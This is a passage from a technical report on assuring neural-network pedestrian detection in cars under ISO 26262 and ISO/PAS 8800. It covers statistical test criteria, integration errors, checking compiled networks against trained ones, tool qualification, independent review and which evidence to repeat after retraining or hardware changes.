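| Separation: the path checker always finishes within 20 ms | Scheduling analysis, and measurements under full load | The calculated worst case is at most 20 ms | One run takes longer than 20 ms |
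| Redundancy: the detector and the lidar check miss the same person in fewer than one scene in a million | Dependent failure analysis, and three million independent scenes | No joint miss | Seven or more joint misses |
| Fault detection: at most 1% of the accelerator's failure rate is dangerous and uncontrolled | Fault injection into the deployed network, including results stuck at zero | The whole 95% confidence range is at or below 1% | The whole range is above 1% |
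| Reaction: after the detector loses a person, the car reacts too late in fewer than 1% of cases | 300 independent tests, from the first wrong image to the response of the brakes | No late reaction | Seven or more late reactions |

If the true rate of late reactions were exactly 1%, 300 tests would produce three on average. The probability of none would be about 5%, so that result supports the claim. The probability of seven or more would be about 3%, so that result refutes it. One to six late reactions would be inconclusive. With one late reaction, the team would need about 470 tests in total to support the claim. It should set the rule for extending the test in advance, since testers who stop whenever the results look good will overestimate safety. The same reasoning applies to three million scenes and a limit of one in a million.

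A run that exceeds the calculated worst case is an additional warning sign for the timing claim. If a run takes 18 ms when the calculated worst case was 17 ms, the checker still meets its deadline, but the calculation is wrong and the team can no longer rely on it for situations it hasn't measured.

The table can also be used to reject the example's own design. Its monitor, which waits for five alarms in a row, reacts too late in about 7% of cases, so 300 tests would produce about 21 late reactions. Requiring only three alarms would reduce the share to about 0.1% under the same assumptions, but the car would react to more false alarms.

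A reviewer should not accept a supplier's ASIL D certificate for its hypervisor as sufficient evidence that the network cannot disturb the arbiter. The certificate covers the hypervisor under the supplier's conditions of use. It does not establish that this project has configured the accelerator's memory access correctly, or that the accelerator leaves enough memory bandwidth for the arbiter. The reviewer needs the configuration and the results of the blocked writes and the load tests.

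To show redundancy, a team might submit contracts with two suppliers and test reports in which each supplier's network misses one person in a thousand, then claim a joint miss rate of one in a million. That figure assumes the networks fail independently, which using separate suppliers does not guarantee. The reviewer should ask where the weights and labels came from and require results for both networks on the same scenes.

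A third file might report 500 tests in which the car began to brake within 200 ms of an alarm. The test procedure, however, shows that testers sent the alarm directly to the arbiter. The measurement therefore left out the slowest and least reliable step, in which the monitor detects the problem. The tests support a claim about the arbiter and the brakes but not the claim about the complete reaction.

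### Integrating the parts

Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a plan for combining AI components step by step into the complete AI system. The team must test components alone where possible, using pass/fail criteria for every component test. It must then verify that the integrated system conforms to the architectural design and satisfies the AI safety requirements. After that, the team validates the AI system within the surrounding vehicle system.

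Each integration step can reveal errors that the previous tests could not:

- The inference engine with the weights: the engine reads the weights in the wrong order.
- Pre-processing with the network: one sends the colours as red, green, blue, and the other expects blue, green, red.
- The detector with the arbiter: one measures distance from the camera and the other from the front bumper.
- All software on the vehicle's computer: memory traffic delays the object list.
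- The computer in the car: heat reduces the processor's clock speed.

Unit tests alone can miss the colour error. Pre-processing passes its tests because it produces the channel order its developers intended, and the network passes because its testers supplied the order used in training. The combined detector may still find most people in bright daylight and fail mainly in poor light, so the team should compare intermediate arrays as well as final detections.

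### Comparing the trained network with the deployed one

Developers train a network on large computers and then compile it for the vehicle's accelerator. The compiler may reduce the precision of the numbers, merge layers or change the order of additions, so the network that runs in the vehicle can differ slightly from the one the developers trained.

Small numerical changes matter near a threshold. Suppose post-processing keeps only boxes with scores above 0.5, and the trained network gives a pedestrian's box a score of 0.507. If the compiled network can represent scores only in steps of 0.02, the score is rounded to 0.50 and post-processing discards the box.

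Overall accuracy can conceal such losses. Suppose the trained network finds 9,950 of 10,000 people and the compiled one finds 9,948. The difference looks negligible, but it could consist of 30 people whom the compiled network has lost and 28 whom it has gained. If the lidar check also misses some of those 30, the earlier evidence for redundancy no longer holds. A useful comparison has the following steps:

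- Freeze the trained network and record a check value for its weights.
- Send identical arrays to both networks, with the compiled one running on the vehicle's processor.
- Match the objects one by one, and include many people with scores close to the threshold.
- Require that the compiled network loses nobody in the path within 30 metres and changes no distance by more than 0.3 metres.
- If it fails, compare the layers in order to find where the results first diverge.
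- Repeat the comparison from the raw camera image, so that it includes both versions of pre-processing.

Salay and Czarnecki judged that the first edition's back-to-back test, which compares a design model with the code, does not apply to machine learning. This seems too strict for a compiled network, because the trained network can serve as the reference. They do stress that trained components may be even more sensitive than ordinary software to differences between the test and target environments. However, a back-to-back test cannot reveal an error that both versions share, such as failing to detect a crouching child.

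The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 devotes part of an annex to the target execution environment, with headings on optimising parameters, analysing differences and knowledge distillation. In distillation, developers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" network. The student has its own weights and will produce different errors, so the team should repeat the full detection tests on it instead of relying on a comparison with the teacher.

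Test results are useful only if they can be reproduced. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and found that none focused on a precisely defined testing configuration and that few researchers had worked on repeatability. A test record should therefore identify the weights, compiler and its settings, operator library, driver, processor, power mode and dataset. Without the compiler version, for example, nobody can decide whether the next version invalidates a result.

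### Confidence in tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 classifies software tools by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and by how likely the team is to prevent or notice that malfunction. These two factors determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Tools at level 1 need no qualification, while the higher levels require evidence such as validation tests of the tool. Part 8 gives the exact rules. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on AI tools, which distinguishes the frameworks used to develop models from the tools that support the safety lifecycle.

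An error in the training framework is often less dangerous than one in the evaluation script. If the framework adjusts the weights badly, the network misses more people and the tests should reveal it. But the team may approve a poor network if the script counts rejected images as correct detections. A simple check is to run the script on results that contain ten known misses and confirm that it reports exactly ten.

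This reasoning fails if training and testing share the faulty tool. Suppose the program that loads images silently skips files whose names contain an accented letter, and one city's recordings all have such names. That city is then missing from both training and testing. The test report looks complete unless someone compares the number of images used with the number stored.

Model checkers, fault injectors and simulators need the same scrutiny because their output becomes evidence. Schmid and colleagues used NuSMV, an open-source model checker, and included its qualification in their verification process. Vendor documents may help. For example, Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for its SCADE development tools, contains a matrix that relates the tools to the clauses of Part 6. Such a matrix shows which requirements a tool may support, but not that the tool works correctly in a particular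 project.

### Independent review

ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* states that verbal statements are not enough to demonstrate safety. Higher ASILs require a functional safety assessment, and the ASIL determines how independent the assessor must be from the development team. The assessment includes confirmation reviews of the safety plan, analyses, concept and safety case, as far as they concern software. It also includes audits of whether the company follows its safety plan and the processes of ISO 26262. The assessor relies on reports from technical reviews of the requirements, architectural design, units, their integration and the analyses of dependent failures.

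Independence also matters for the data, because developers who choose the verification images may leave out conditions they never considered in training. In the driving example, the reviewers should include someone who understands machine learning and someone who can read a scheduling analysis, since one person rarely has both skills.

An assessor may find that little of this evidence exists. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers and asked six to evaluate their proposals. Some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company-wide frameworks for conforming to it were largely absent. Problems arose throughout the process of building, testing and releasing software. The sample is too small to estimate how many companies lack such frameworks, but the finding is plausible because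 the specification is so recent.

### What to repeat after a change

Fixing a network after a late review can take much more work than rewriting code, because the team may have to collect data, retrain the network and verify it again. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld therefore recommend making conformance part of everyday development. This requires a record of what each piece of evidence depends on. The following table gives a starting point for the driving example.

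| Evidence | Retraining with the same layers | New compiler version for the network | New processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the arbiter's logic | Keep | Keep | Keep if the timing assumptions still hold |
| Memory protection | Keep | Check the new memory addresses | Repeat |
| Timing and interference | Confirm with a short test | Repeat | Repeat |
| Trained and compiled networks compared | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
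| Detection and joint misses | Repeat | Repeat if the comparison finds relevant changes | Repeat if the comparison finds relevant changes |
| Fault injection | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat with new failure rates and error patterns |
| Activation bounds and stored checksums | Recalculate | Check, and recalculate if layers or number formats change | Check, and recalculate if layers or number formats change |
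| Monitor thresholds and error rates | Repeat | Repeat if activations or outputs change | Repeat, including the delay |

A compiler update can disable a safety mechanism without changing the network's detections. Suppose range supervision checks the array passed between two layers, and the new compiler merges those layers. The array no longer exists, so the check either fails to build or reads memory that the network no longer writes to, in which case it never raises an alarm. The team should inject a fault after every compiler update and confirm that the check still raises an alarm.

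Vehicle variants multiply this work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's interviewees described a heavy testing burden at the interface between software and hardware. A carmaker with three cameras, two processors and four supported software versions has 24 combinations to test. It can test fewer only if it can explain why a result from one combination applies to another. For example, the result of a memory protection test may apply to all three cameras if they use the same driver and buffers.

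ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, renewed validation, approval and redeployment in Clause 14, which also calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Repeating a test on the same dataset gradually weakens its result, however. Suppose a network that is slightly too poor has a 5% chance of passing the detection test by luck. If the team tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is:

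1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Results from successive versions of a network are usually related, so the real figure will differ, but the danger is the same. Once developers use failures on the verification data to improve the network, those images become development data. The team can keep them to check that old errors do not return, but it needs scenes that have not influenced any earlier version to decide whether to release the retrained network.
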